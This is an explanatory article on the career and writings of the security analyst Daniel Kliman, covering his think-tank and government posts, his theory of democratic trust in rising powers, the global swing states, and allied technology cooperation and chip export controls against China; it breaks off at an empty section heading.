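# Daniel Kliman: career, writings and views on China, alliances and technology

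## Kliman's career in think tanks and government

Daniel M. Kliman is an American specialist in Asian security who has spent most of his career on how the United States and its allies should deal with the rise of China. He has worked on this question at the Pentagon, the State Department, two Washington policy institutes and, for a time, a company that builds high-speed aircraft. Since October 2025 he has been senior vice president for global power shifts at the German Marshall Fund of the United States (GMF). He is also an officer in the Navy Reserve. In his writing, much of it co-authored, he argues that democracies trust rising democracies more than rising autocracies, that the United States should develop technology with its allies, and that democracies should respond jointly to China's digital and information activities abroad.

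Kliman holds a bachelor's degree in political science from Stanford University and a PhD in politics from Princeton University, according to GMF. He has published two books, one on Japan's security strategy after the September 11 attacks and one on how democracies manage rising powers. In *Startups and national security* (2022), a podcast from Hermeus, the aircraft company where he then worked, he jokingly listed his doctorate under "bad life choices". He said he had stayed in the library a lot and written about American competition with China.

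Kliman's first think tank post was as a visiting fellow in the Asia-Pacific program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He later worked at the German Marshall Fund (GMF). CNAS (2019) lists the two posts in that order, without dates.

### Two institutes and their traffic with government

Both are think tanks, non-profit organizations that research public policy and present proposals to officials, legislators and journalists. CNAS works on defense and foreign policy. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who had held Pentagon posts under President Clinton, founded it in Washington in 2007. Foundations, individuals, companies (including large arms manufacturers) and governments (including foreign ones) fund its work. This matters when reading a CNAS paper on military technology, because some of the donors sell that technology. CNAS publishes its donors' names.

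GMF is older and, despite its name, is an American institution. West Germany gave the founding money in 1972 in thanks for the Marshall Plan, the American aid program that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. GMF has its headquarters in Washington and offices in Europe. It publishes research, makes grants and runs programs for younger leaders. Its income today comes from governments, foundations, companies and its own endowment.

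People often move between institutes like these and the government. An incoming American president fills roughly 4,000 posts with political appointees, most of whom leave when the president does, and think tanks employ many of them between government jobs. Flournoy left CNAS in 2009 to run the Pentagon's policy office, where Kliman later worked. Karen Donfried, GMF's president, left to become an assistant secretary of state in the Biden administration, according to HSToday's *Heather A. Conley Named Next President of the German Marshall Fund*. Stephanie Miley, a diplomat with more than 35 years in the Foreign Service, moved the other way and joined the part of GMF that Kliman now runs, according to GMF's *Stephanie Miley Joins German Marshall Fund of the United States* (2026).

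The obvious worry is that a researcher who hopes for a government job, or whose salary depends on a contractor's gift, has reasons to avoid certain conclusions. The usual defense is that people who have worked inside a department know what it can do and write proposals it can use. Kliman's own career shows how closely think tanks and government can be linked. During his first government job, he was formally on leave from GMF, according to *Daniel Kliman*, a biography from another Washington institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD).

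### GMF and the Young Strategists Forum

Kliman spent three years at GMF early in his career, first as a transatlantic fellow and then as a senior advisor in the Asia program. According to CNAS, he worked at the Pentagon in the three years before he joined its staff in 2017, so he probably arrived at GMF around 2011 and left for the government around 2014.

He started a line of research there on emerging powers that led to his work with Richard Fontaine of CNAS on "global swing states": Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey, large democracies whose choices could strengthen or weaken the existing international order. He also created the Young Strategists Forum to educate emerging leaders from the United States, Japan and other democracies about "geopolitical competition in the Asia-Pacific region," according to CNAS's *Dr. Daniel Kliman*.

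The forum, which first met in March 2012, takes place in Tokyo with funding from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation. GMF's *Young Strategists Forum* sets out the format. Applicants must be between 28 and 42 and may be academics, journalists, politicians, officials, business people or military officers. The program centers on a 36-hour simulation in which participants play the United States and the main regional powers. Each side has long-term goals and must spend limited military, diplomatic and economic resources as crises keep breaking out. A debriefing follows, then a study tour that includes a military facility. Since the US-Japan alliance is the central theme, the program prepares people to work on the alliance more than it debates whether the alliance should exist. By GMF's count, 162 people have taken part, and the next forum is due in February 2027.

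### The Pentagon and the Third Offset strategy

At the Pentagon, Kliman was Senior Advisor for Asia Integration in the policy office, the civilian staff that advises the secretary of defense on strategy and on relations with other countries' militaries. CNAS said his work covered long-term strategy in the Asia-Pacific, maritime issues, and defense innovation involving allies and partners. Neither CNAS nor GMF lists an earlier Pentagon post for him.

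The largest item in that portfolio was the Third Offset strategy. An offset strategy uses another military advantage to counter a rival's greater numbers when matching them is impossible or too expensive. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet army larger than any NATO could afford to raise. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon turned to stealth aircraft, better sensors and guided munitions accurate enough to hit individual targets. This second lead lasted for decades, but by the early 2010s China and Russia had precise missiles of their own, and China could threaten the airfields and aircraft carriers on which American plans for the western Pacific depended.

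Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel responded in November 2014 with a program to look for a third offset in robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing. His deputy, Robert Work, who had been chief executive of CNAS until that year, led the effort. Work put the most emphasis on combining people and machines, for instance software that sorts sensor data for a commander who still makes the decision, or uncrewed craft that operate alongside crewed ones. The armed forces also had to work out new ways of fighting with the equipment and try them in war games and exercises.

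Much of the technology on Hagel's list came from commercial companies, so China could buy it, copy it or develop it too. This had been less of a problem for the second offset, because stealth came out of secret military programs. On the Hermeus podcast, Kliman started from this problem in explaining what he had learned at the Pentagon. He said that China poured resources into technology for both military and civilian use and increasingly obliged its civilian companies to work with the armed forces. The United States is not a command economy and could not do the same, so it had to find terms on which commercial firms and the Pentagon would want to work together. He pointed to the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in Silicon Valley for this purpose, as an early attempt.

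Kliman's contribution to the Third Offset is hard to judge. CNAS calls him the principal Asia expert for the strategy's "development and implementation" and says he carried out several international engagements on defense innovation, but it does not link him to a particular decision or document. The description fits the rest of his portfolio, since China was one of the two rivals the strategy addressed and U.S. allies in Asia host many of the bases within range of Chinese missiles. The Third Offset label faded after the change of administration in January 2017, but concern about China's military technology continued.

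### Directing the Asia-Pacific program at CNAS

Kliman returned to CNAS as a senior fellow in August 2017. Urwitz (2017), in *Dr. Daniel Kliman, former Senior Advisor for Asia Integration at DoD*, announced that Kliman would cover competition with China, closer integration of America's allies, military advantage in the Asia-Pacific and the protection of America's "innovation edge". The role seems very similar to his Pentagon job.

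On May 22, 2019, CNAS named him director of its Asia-Pacific Security Program. He succeeded Patrick Cronin, who had left for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. Kliman led the program's research on China, American alliances in the region and the threat from North Korea. The program also contributed to center-wide work on economic competition with China, 5G mobile networks and what CNAS called "high-tech illiberalism". Fontaine, by then the center's chief executive, singled out Kliman's research on Southeast Asia, American economic strategy and the Belt and Road, China's program of building infrastructure abroad.

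CNAS later renamed the program the Indo-Pacific Security Program, so Kliman's biographies use both names. It was the only CNAS program he directed. Andrea Kendall-Taylor directed the Transatlantic Security Program, which deals with Europe and Russia, and the two programs wrote a joint report on Chinese and Russian influence campaigns online. While director, Kliman also co-wrote a 2020 report on pooling technology with allies.

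### The Navy Reserve and a hypersonic startup

Kliman has been a Navy Reserve officer since 2015, when he was working at the Pentagon. In 2020 he deployed to US Naval Forces Central Command, which is based in Bahrain and covers the Persian Gulf, the Red Sea and the Arabian Sea.

The deployment seems to have changed his mind more about where he could be useful than about China. He recalled on the podcast that two decades of counter-terrorism had shaped the equipment he saw in the region for "a very specific problem set", while competition with a major power needed more advanced technology and more capital. He concluded that the United States competes by building companies whose products have both civilian and military uses, and he went to work for one.

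The "venture-backed, defense and aerospace startup" that GMF mentions is Hermeus, which announced on September 13, 2021 that Kliman had joined as Director for National Security Strategy and would head its new Washington operation (Hermeus, 2021). The Atlanta-based company was developing aircraft to fly at Mach 5, five times the speed of sound. Its long-term aim was a passenger jet, and it planned to develop military aircraft along the way. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force awards contract to Hermeus* describes a $60 million contract, jointly funded by the company and the Air Force, to speed up that work.

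When Kliman argued in these years that the country needed innovative companies to prevail against China, he was speaking for a company that sold to the Pentagon. He had a stake in the argument, though he had drawn much the same lesson from his years in government. A guest on his podcast, Sarah Mineiro, a consultant who had served with him at the Pentagon, also questioned one of his premises. When he asked her why the United States could no longer move quickly on new military technology, she doubted that it ever had. She attributed much of the delay to the process by which the Pentagon decides what it needs before it buys anything. She said government auditors had looked into how long this step takes and found that nobody was keeping track. If she is right, more startups alone will not make the Pentagon faster.

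### The State Department and the return to GMF

Kliman was still at Hermeus when the company published that conversation on September 12, 2022. He then returned to government as director of the China Division of the Global Engagement Center (GEC), the State Department office charged with countering foreign propaganda and disinformation. He held that post by October 26, 2023, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) released *Chinese Information Manipulation*, a podcast episode in which he discussed the GEC's report on China, published four weeks earlier. He therefore joined the State Department sometime in the 13 months between the two podcasts.

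The end date is less certain. The GEC closed in late 2024 and its successor office in April 2025, according to GMF's *Washington Is Helping Beijing “Tell China's Story Well”*. GMF credits Kliman with civilian government service under "the current and previous three" presidential administrations. GMF hired him in October 2025, so those are the second Trump, Biden, first Trump and Obama administrations. He must therefore have been a civilian official for at least part of 2025, after the GEC had closed, though GMF does not name the post.

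GMF announced his return on October 1, 2025. As senior vice president for global power shifts, he sits on the executive team and oversees what GMF calls a "pillar", a group of programs under one head. According to GMF's *Dr. Daniel Kliman joins German Marshall Fund of the United States*, the new pillar's task is to adapt the US-European partnership to "a shifting global landscape". The pillar houses GMF's work on the Indo-Pacific, on southern and wider Europe, and on strategic foresight, and it has been adding people who know the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. This brief is broader than any he had held before, and the first to start from Europe rather than Asia.

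In the announcement, GMF also credits him with shaping how the United States adapted its alliances in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. GMF was praising its own senior hire, and it does not name a policy that changed because of him. In 2025 the Navy also called him back to active duty to work on the Defense Innovation Unit's global partnerships. He had watched the unit's beginnings from the Pentagon about ten years earlier.

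## Why democracies trust some rising powers and not others

Kliman's main scholarly work is about how democracies react when another country is catching up with them. In *Fateful Transitions* (2014), published while he was GMF's senior adviser for Asia, he argues that the reaction depends heavily on whether the rising country is a democracy or an autocracy. According to a summary by the Clements Center (2015), a national security institute at the University of Texas, he claims that since the late nineteenth century the major democracies have tended to accommodate rising democracies and become suspicious of rising autocracies.

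Kliman had set out much of the reasoning four years earlier in *China's Risky Bet Against History* (2010), an article in the magazine The Diplomat. He wrote it with Michael Green, who had been the senior Asia official on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff. Green and Kliman write more bluntly than most academics, calling the importance of regime type "an iron law of history".

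### How openness produces trust

An established power has to guess what a rising country will do with strength it does not yet have. Promises do not help much, because a country planning a war would make the same promises as one that wanted peace. In Kliman's account, a rising democracy provides better evidence without meaning to.

A free press makes a rising democracy easier to trust. Newspapers report what politicians say about foreign policy, who opposes them and what voters want, so foreign diplomats can see a change of policy coming and work out why a politician made a threat and whether he meant it. Checks and balances make policy steadier, since a president who needs the legislature's consent cannot easily reverse it overnight. They also make policy easier to follow, because the legislature debates it in public.

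Dividing power also gives foreigners more people to talk to. Green and Kliman call this "access", by which they mean influencing another state's decisions from inside by lobbying officials, playing one department off against another, or winning over groups the government listens to. A country that can influence its rival's policy has less reason to fear that rival.

In an autocracy, a few people decide in private and censor the newspapers. Outsiders then have to judge the country's intentions by its weapons and disputes, which rarely make them clear. A new fleet, for example, might be meant for defense or conquest. A cautious government prepares to defend itself against conquest, and the rising country takes these preparations as hostility and arms further. Both sides then have good reason for their initial suspicion.

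By Kliman's argument, a rising democracy could seize territory and still worry its rivals less than a peaceful autocracy would, if they could see roughly where it meant to stop. He also breaks democracy into parts he can measure. The contents list accompanying his closing chapter, *Implications for the Twenty-First Century*, includes appendices on coding checks and balances and measuring press freedom.

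Kliman draws on two older theories. One is democratic peace theory, which explains why democracies very rarely fight each other by their shared norms or by the difficulty of taking a democracy to war. Kliman asks whether an established democracy conciliates a rising state or competes with it, a choice that comes earlier and may never lead to war.

Power transition theory holds that war between great powers is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order becomes as powerful as the state that leads it. A. F. K. Organski proposed the theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler published early tests of it in 1980, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-2* (2020). In *Past Eras of Great Power Competition* (2020), Lynch and Hoffman surveyed studies of power transitions since 1500 and found that the vast majority of these transitions involved a war between great powers.

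Kliman adds that a rising state's openness, whatever its aims, helps explain why some transitions go better than others. Political scientist Steve Chan, whose book is the subject of the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, objects to the common assumption that rising powers always want to overturn the order. Kliman can accept this objection, since a secretive country may frighten its neighbors even if it is content with the existing order.

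### Britain, the United States and imperial Germany

In the 1890s Britain had the world's largest empire and navy, but the United States and imperial Germany were catching up. Both built large fleets and quarreled with Britain over territory. By 1906 Britain had brought home most of its forces from North America and the Caribbean, leaving the United States dominant there, but it went to war with Germany in 1914.

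Green and Kliman begin the American half of the comparison with a dispute between Britain and Venezuela over the border of British Guiana. In December 1895 President Grover Cleveland announced that the United States would decide where the border lay and enforce the decision. This was on its face a threat of war, but British observers could see that Cleveland's Democratic Party faced a hard presidential election and that defying Britain was popular. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, called the ultimatum an "electioneering dodge", and the dispute went to arbitration. Britain gave way in disputes over the Panama Canal and the Alaskan border, and Green and Kliman say that the same openness of American politics kept American posturing in those disputes from feeding British mistrust.

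British diplomats also had many Americans they could try to influence. They mixed with senators and cabinet members and deliberately built up an "English faction" in New York and Washington. Green and Kliman's best example is the Open Door notes of 1899, in which Secretary of State John Hay asked the other powers to keep trade with China open to all. Britain wanted this, and Green and Kliman say Hay's British friends had practically dictated it.

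The British found Germany much harder to understand. The constitution put foreign policy in the hands of Kaiser Wilhelm II, who met his advisers in secret, and the authorities censored the press. German policy was therefore only as predictable as the Kaiser, whom some British officials considered "not quite sane". One British diplomat called Germany "a mystery" and could not tell whether it wanted to destroy England or had particular aims that England could help it achieve. The Reichstag, the German parliament, had too little power over foreign policy to be worth lobbying, and another diplomat reported that the Kaiser and his circle were hostile. Lacking other evidence, the British judged Germany by its battleships and its colonial disputes in Africa and Samoa. They took precautions, Germany responded, and a naval arms race began.

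The German navy fits this argument poorly, because Germany did not hide its plans. The Reichstag passed laws in 1898 and 1900 that fixed the number of battleships, and the government said publicly that the fleet had to make war dangerous even for the greatest naval power. British officials may have been unsure what the Kaiser wanted in Africa, but the fleet alarmed them most. A more open Germany with the same navy would probably have alarmed them too.

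### The Soviet Union, China and Japan

Kliman's later cases are all autocracies. He treats American mistrust of the Soviet Union as another instance of the pattern, one that led to a Cold War of more than 40 years. He then examines how the United States and Japan have seen China's rise.

In their 2010 article, which gives the reasoning on China in most detail, Green and Kliman argue that state secrecy and a controlled press force outsiders to treat China's military power as a guide to its intentions. Outsiders also have poor access, because the foreign ministry has little influence, business leaders depend on the Communist Party, and the armed forces, the institution outsiders can see into least, seemed to be gaining influence over foreign policy. When China became more assertive in its territorial disputes around 2010, officials and scholars from Delhi to Washington could not agree on why.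 Some blamed the military, while others blamed the coming change of leadership or nationalists online. Green had seen the same problem in government in 2001, when the Bush administration could not work out how Beijing was making its decisions after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane.

Green and Kliman wanted Washington to press for political reform in China, but slowly. They thought sudden democratization would be dangerous because it would empower a nationalistic public before China had courts and institutions to restrain the government. They also suggested that even a Chinese equivalent of the National Security Council would make policy easier to follow. Xi Jinping created a national security commission in late 2013, but it focuses largely on threats inside China and meets in secret. Foreign worry about China has grown since, which suggests that a new institution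 does little for trust if outsiders cannot see how it works.

In his first book, *Japan's Security Strategy in the Post-9/11 World* (2006), Kliman argued that the years after September 11, 2001 were a turning point for Japan, when leaders and voters came to see security in terms of power and threat, and legal and moral restraints on using the armed forces weakened. He called this a "new realpolitik". His evidence was newspaper polls, many interviews and Japan's unprecedented decisions to send naval ships to the Indian Ocean, introduce missile defense and send troops to help rebuild Iraq. Observing Japan's review, *Book of week 13* (2007), praised his account of North Korea's part in the change and noted that the book, despite its title, follows Japanese policy from the end of the Cold War. Hughes (2022), in *Japan as a Global Military Power*, also finds a fundamental shift, but spread over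 three decades. Kliman seems to have been right about the direction, though 2001 looks less like a turning point over that longer period.

### Rival explanations

*Fateful Transitions* received warm endorsements, including one from Bruce Russett of Yale, a leading scholar of the democratic peace, who wrote that it might be the best book on great-power relations in the coming transition. But publishers print only favorable endorsements. Several other explanations also fit the British comparison at least as well as the book's.

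Distance is the simplest alternative explanation for why Britain gave way to the United States but not to Germany. The German fleet sat across the North Sea from England, while the American fleet was an ocean away. Stephen Walt, who wrote a realist chapter on Sino-American relations in *Will China's Rise Be Peaceful* (Toje 2017), has long argued that states respond to a rival's nearness and offensive weapons as well as its total strength and apparent intentions. By that standard Germany was the greater threat, whatever its form of government. Britain was still exposed to the United States in Canada, whose long border it could hardly have defended, but that weakness gave it a reason to give way with or without trust.

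Britain was also becoming overstretched. A Times Higher Education review of *Safe Passage*, Kori Schake's history of the Anglo-American transition, describes British statesmen who doubted that their power would last and feared taking on too much. The timing of the Venezuelan crisis supports this. Salisbury at first rejected the American demands. In January 1896, days after the Kaiser enraged Britain by congratulating the Boers of the Transvaal on defeating a British raid, the cabinet faced two quarrels and pushed Salisbury to settle the American one through arbitration.

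A treaty does not show whether a concession came from trust or weakness. Private remarks can show this, and Kliman is right to examine them. But Salisbury's remark about an "electioneering dodge" shows only that he understood Cleveland, not that he would have stood firm against a president he took seriously.

Green and Kliman answer the objection that Britain trusted the Americans because they were fellow English-speakers. They accept that Anglo-Saxon solidarity made the United States more popular with the British public, but say that the country's leaders cared about predictability and access. The interviewer in ChinaTalk's *Paul Kennedy on Great Powers* points out that Britain had close ties with Germany too, which supports their argument. The Kaiser was Queen Victoria's grandson. But Arthur Balfour, a cabinet minister and later prime minister, shared the public's feeling, saying in 1896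 that war with the United States would have some of the horror of a civil war.

The small number of cases is a harder problem. The United States is the only rising democracy among Kliman's main examples, which also include Germany (twice), the Soviet Union and China. His claim that democracies reassure therefore rests mostly on one transition, which RAND's *Book Review* (2018) calls "one of the happier aberrations of geopolitics". The 2010 article adds Japan, which became an economic giant without becoming a strategic rival. But Japan was an American ally with American troops on its soil, so Washington had other reasons to feel safe. Kliman lists the cases he left out in an appendix, which at least lets readers question the selection. Ma and Kang, in *Beyond Power Transitions*, object that power transition theory as a whole rests on European examples, and look instead at 1,500 years of East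 Asian history.

British policy in the 1930s, the subject of Kliman's chapter "Germany Resurgent", is the most difficult case for his argument. Nazi Germany was far more closed than the Kaiser's Germany, so on that argument Britain should have mistrusted it early. Instead Britain signed a naval agreement with Hitler in 1935 and helped him take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. One possible defense is that Britain feared Germany and made concessions to buy time while it rearmed. That would explain some of the record, but not why Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word.

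Stacie Goddard's explanation fits this case better. In *When Right Makes Might*, the subject of a 2020 roundtable by Krebs, Edelstein and Murray (*Roundtable XI-14*), she argues that established powers respond to how a rising state justifies its demands. Hitler said for years that he wanted only equality and self-determination for Germans, principles that the British accepted. If she is right, an autocracy can reassure a democracy for a long time by justifying its demands with principles the democracy shares. According to Law & Liberty, Jonathan Kirshner also uses Britain's hesitation to argue against realists who look mainly at the structure of the international system.

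Regime type probably matters, but "iron law" is too strong a term. Secrecy makes an already threatening country more frightening, and openness helped Britain accept a change it could not easily have prevented.

### The global swing states

If democracies have little to fear from one another's rise, rising democracies might be useful to Washington. Two years before the book came out, Kliman and Fontaine (2012) proposed closer partnerships with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey in *Global Swing States*. They took the name from American presidential elections, where campaigns focus on states that could go either way.

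Kliman and Fontaine chose Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey for their large and growing economies, central positions in or between regions, democratic governments and rising influence. India's economy was worth roughly $4 trillion after adjusting for price differences, Brazil's more than $2 trillion, and Indonesia's and Turkey's about $1 trillion each. All four countries wanted to change the international order but not scrap it. Kliman and Fontaine thought that democracy gave these countries the potential to support an order with liberal values, which they did not expect of China or Russia.

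They used "the international order" to mean mainly the rules on trade, finance, the use of the seas, nuclear weapons and human rights. The United States and Europe had long carried most of the cost of upholding these rules, and both were cutting their budgets after the financial crisis. The hope was that the four would take on some of the work.

Brazil's record was already mixed. It had pledged up to $10 billion to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but had also helped halt global trade talks. It had signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty but refused a stricter inspection agreement. In 2010 Brazil and Turkey negotiated their own nuclear deal with Iran, and when the permanent members of the UN Security Council rejected it, both voted against new sanctions. Kliman and Fontaine found India more supportive of the international order, except on trade. Indonesia had the least capacity to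 act outside its region.

They advised Washington to deal with each country separately and to do four things:

- build on the international responsibilities that each had already accepted;
- meet some of their demands for a larger say in international institutions;
- help them develop the capacity at home to do more abroad;
- give them more American money and attention.

All four wanted a larger role at the United Nations, but the United States had fully endorsed only India for a permanent seat on the Security Council. *The West and Global Swing States*, from Italy's Institute of International Affairs, recommends making the rules of the international order more attractive to the four without changing its basic character, and persuading them that strong rules are their best way of managing China's rise. In *Could Rise of Global Swing States Reduce US Interest in Europe?*, a German Marshall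 Fund podcast with Kliman, the political scientist Alfredo Valladão warned that an American turn toward these countries could reduce Europe's influence.

The four countries have remained uncommitted for longer than Kliman and Fontaine hoped. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey voted at the United Nations to condemn the invasion and India abstained, but none of the four joined the Western sanctions. A year later, GMF described the swing states as highly pragmatic and said they did not see themselves as bound to an American-led order.

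In their 2012 report, Kliman and Fontaine also underestimated the BRICS, the group then made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. They doubted that it could expand to other rising powers and noted that Indonesia and Turkey preferred to deal with its members one by one. The group's development bank was only a proposal when Keck (2013) asked them about it in *The Interview*, but it opened in 2015. Turkey sought to join the group in 2024, and Indonesia became a full member in January 2025.

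In June 2025, Fontaine and Gibbs McKinley, a CNAS researcher, revised the idea in *Global Swing States and the New Great Power Competition*. They still want to preserve the main parts of the order, but they add Saudi Arabia and South Africa to the list and call all six countries "multi-aligned". Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so a country no longer has to be a democracy to qualify. Turkey's place on the original list had already become harder to defend on democratic grounds, because in March 2025 its authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and the leading opposition candidate for president.

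Washington did not stick to the advice either. In August 2025 it imposed 50 percent tariffs on many goods from India and Brazil, so it is hard to say how the two countries would have responded to the patient diplomacy Kliman and Fontaine had in mind. India's rise supports Kliman's argument about trust better than it supports the pair's hopes for the international order. American governments have mostly welcomed that rise, though a government worried about China would have reason to welcome a strong India even if India were not a democracy. India has meanwhile kept buying Russian oil. By 2020 Kliman was focusing more on a narrower group, the democracies with leading technology sectors.

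## Pooling technology with allies to compete with China

Many of the commercial companies whose technology the Pentagon wants are not American. From 2018 to 2020, Kliman and several co-authors wrote about how the United States could develop such technology with its allies and keep it from China.

### From the Five Eyes to a larger group

Kliman's early proposals dealt with a small group of allies. In *How the Five Eyes Can Harness Commercial Innovation* (Defense One, 2018), he and Brendan Thomas-Noone, a researcher in Australia, discussed the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About 1,000 defense scientists from the five countries already worked together, but each government was setting up its own office to deal with startups. The two suggested a joint prize competition, a shared fund for prototypes, and a "foundry" where entrepreneurs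 from all five countries would build companies around a military need. They expected export controls to cause trouble, and each government's wish to spend its money at home to cause more.

Kliman then led a much broader study with Ely Ratner, CNAS's director of studies, after Congress asked for an independent assessment of American strategy in the Indo-Pacific. *Rising to the China Challenge*, which CNAS published in January 2020, had 13 authors and covered military deterrence, technology, economics, diplomacy, ideology and the training of officials. It called for the United States to rebuild its own strengths as well as resist China. Two months later, Kliman repeated one of its recommendations, joint controls on the machines that make computer chips, in his main work on technology.

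### The case for an alliance innovation base

*Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* (2020) proposed a community in which the United States and its allies would develop technology together and protect it with aligned rules. Kliman wrote it with Ben FitzGerald, a former Pentagon acquisition official, and Kristine Lee and Joshua Fitt, who worked in his program at CNAS. The Government of Japan funded the report, and Norway's government arranged a study tour for it. Both countries are among its case studies, and Japan gets a separate set of recommendations. The report is frank about weak security in Japanese university laboratories, but its sponsor had a clear interest in the subject.

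They begin with the growth of Chinese research. China's spending on research and development had risen from 0.72 percent of its economy in 1991 to 2.19 percent, and they expected it to overtake American spending, then about half a trillion dollars a year, before the end of the 2020s. In 2017 China's patent office received 1.2 million applications, more than double the American number, though many were of doubtful quality.

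The countries of the OECD, a mostly wealthy group that includes the United States and many of its allies, spent more than two and a half times as much on research as China. Together, the United States and its allies also had more than twice as many doctoral candidates as China, and 1.5 billion people online compared with China's 840 million.

These totals measure what allied countries have, which is much more than they would share. Companies do most of the research, and Samsung will not hand its results to an American competitor just because their governments are allies. Rush Doshi, who co-wrote *Rising to the China Challenge*, still made the argument for pooling in 2026. His *Balancing a Bigger China* calls the idea "allied scale" and compares America's position to Britain's in 1900.

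Kliman and colleagues also argue that one country's controls leave gaps. They say that when Congress tightened the screening of foreign investment in 2018, Beijing responded by turning to American allies it saw as easier targets. Their examples show Chinese interest in allied technology but not this shift, because they began before 2018. The Chinese appliance maker Midea had American clearance to take over the German robotics company Kuka by the end of 2016, and the Chinese army had sent more than 2,500 scientists to foreign universities since 2007. Still, a control does little if a buyer can get the same technology from another country.

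Allies have reasons not to close these gaps. They may lose exports, investment and research money, and China may retaliate by keeping its tourists and students at home. Few allies feared China enough to accept these losses for nothing, so Kliman and his colleagues wanted Washington to offer rewards in return. They pointed to Britain, which in January 2020 let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, supply part of its 5G network despite American pleas. But in July American pressure led Britain to reverse that decision without such a reward, after new export rules put Huawei's supply of chips in doubt.

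### Four allies with different worries

The authors studied Japan, Australia, Israel and Norway to see what allies might accept. They visited all but Australia and drew on nearly 40 off-the-record interviews.

| Ally | View of China | What it could offer | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Close to Washington's | The world's third-largest research spending; missile production | A new joint defense project; wider markets; joint export controls |
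| Australia | Its main long-term challenge | Large test ranges; rare earths; experience of academic espionage | Access to allied defense markets; privileges for meeting protection standards |
| Israel | Mostly an economic opportunity | Startups; missile defense; trials in active operations | Closer security ties with Washington; an alternative to Huawei |
| Norway | A growing concern, behind Russia | Tiny drones; remote weapon stations; Arctic testing | Export markets; simpler compliance rules |

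Japan agreed with Washington most closely, but military technology was difficult to develop there because most companies and laboratories did not want to be seen working with the defense ministry, given the country's wartime past. In Israel, military service gave the army and startups a shared network of people, but the government's planned investment screening would not cover commercial technology, where Chinese investors already had a sizable presence. Australia had hosted more researchers linked to the Chinese army than any other Five Eyes country.

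China retaliated against Norway by boycotting its salmon for nearly seven years after the dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. Norway's main worry was still Russia, its neighbor.

In 2019 opinion polls, the allies' views of China differed widely, with about 85 percent of Japanese holding an unfavorable view compared with 25 percent of Israelis. This fits poorly with Kliman's earlier argument that democracies become suspicious of rising autocracies. Israel is a democracy, but it is far from China and has enemies much closer to home.

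### Principles and recommendations

From these cases Kliman and colleagues drew five design principles:

- use many small arrangements, so that allies with different fears and skills can join different ones;
- give allies economic benefits as they tighten their protection of technology;
- work on narrow problems, which allies can solve together without agreeing on the main enemy;
- show gains for everyone, to weaken each country's habit of buying from its own firms;
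- involve politicians, the public and companies from the start.

The third principle is the most practical. For example, Norway and Japan could both use better ways to watch large areas of sea, though Norway would be looking for Russian submarines and Japan for Chinese ships.

Most of the recommendations are modest. The Pentagon would spend more on finding foreign technology and have some defense attachés look for it from their embassies. Washington would give allies a more precise list of the technologies it wanted to keep from China, and a database of risky Chinese institutions and researchers. Allies would share test ranges and pay jointly into innovation funds. The foundry proposal appears again, this time with Japan and Israel as the likely first partners.

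The rewards for protecting technology would be harder to deliver. The Treasury already exempted some investors from Australia, Canada and Britain from parts of its security review, but buying a controlling stake still triggered a review. Kliman and his colleagues wanted clear standards that would let more countries qualify, and a list of trusted investors who could skip the review altogether. They also wanted allies to get easier access to American defense contracts, though they admitted that Congress would almost certainly refuse.

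AI is one technology among several in this work. In 2018 Thomas-Noone and Kliman recommended starting with "less controversial" security uses of AI, such as tracking foreign influence campaigns online and spotting payments that break sanctions. The 2020 report treats large amounts of data as an advantage in AI and recommends that the United States and Japan pool anonymized government data for companies and researchers in both countries. That emphasis now looks dated, since American policy on AI and China has centered on advanced chips since 2022. Neither work discusses AI safety or alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

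### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Chipmaking equipment is the clearest test of the argument. Some machines deposit thin films on a silicon wafer, others print the circuit pattern with light, and others etch it. China's chip industry was years behind the leaders and depended on imported machines. Companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held about 90 percent of the market for this equipment.

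If Washington alone forbids the American company Applied Materials to sell an etching machine to China, Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell a similar one. China loses little, and Applied Materials loses income that would have paid for its next machine. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and a ban on American exports does not stop it from selling them to China.

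Washington can claim authority over foreign products that contain American parts or technology, but Kliman and colleagues warned that such rules give allied companies a reason to keep their best work away from Americans. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree on lists of sensitive exports, is also hard to use because its members, including Russia, decide by consensus and each government applies the lists as it chooses. An agreement among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would avoid these problems. Kliman and colleagues advised Washington to start with Japan, which was already worried about China, and then join it in approaching the Dutch.

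The three governments did reach an agreement, but only after the United States had imposed wide controls by itself in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to add their own, which took effect that July and September. In the meantime, American companies complained that their foreign competitors could still sell to China. Washington had also barred Americans from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, a rule the two allies did not copy in 2023. That August, Huawei released a phone with a surprisingly advanced Chinese-made chip, which analysts believed was produced on older Dutch machines. The allied controls slowed China's progress and made it more expensive, but did not stop it.

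Under American pressure, the Dutch government had already held back ASML's license to ship its most advanced machine to China in 2019, so the CNAS reports should not be credited with this outcome. Ratner and Doshi both worked in the Biden administration when the later controls came in, so their earlier study may have had some influence, but it had 13 authors and the idea was already in circulation. The agreement also did not depend much on the rewards that Kliman and his colleagues thought allies would need. One such reward came later, in December 2024, when Washington extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

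### Arms licenses and the Defense Innovation Unit

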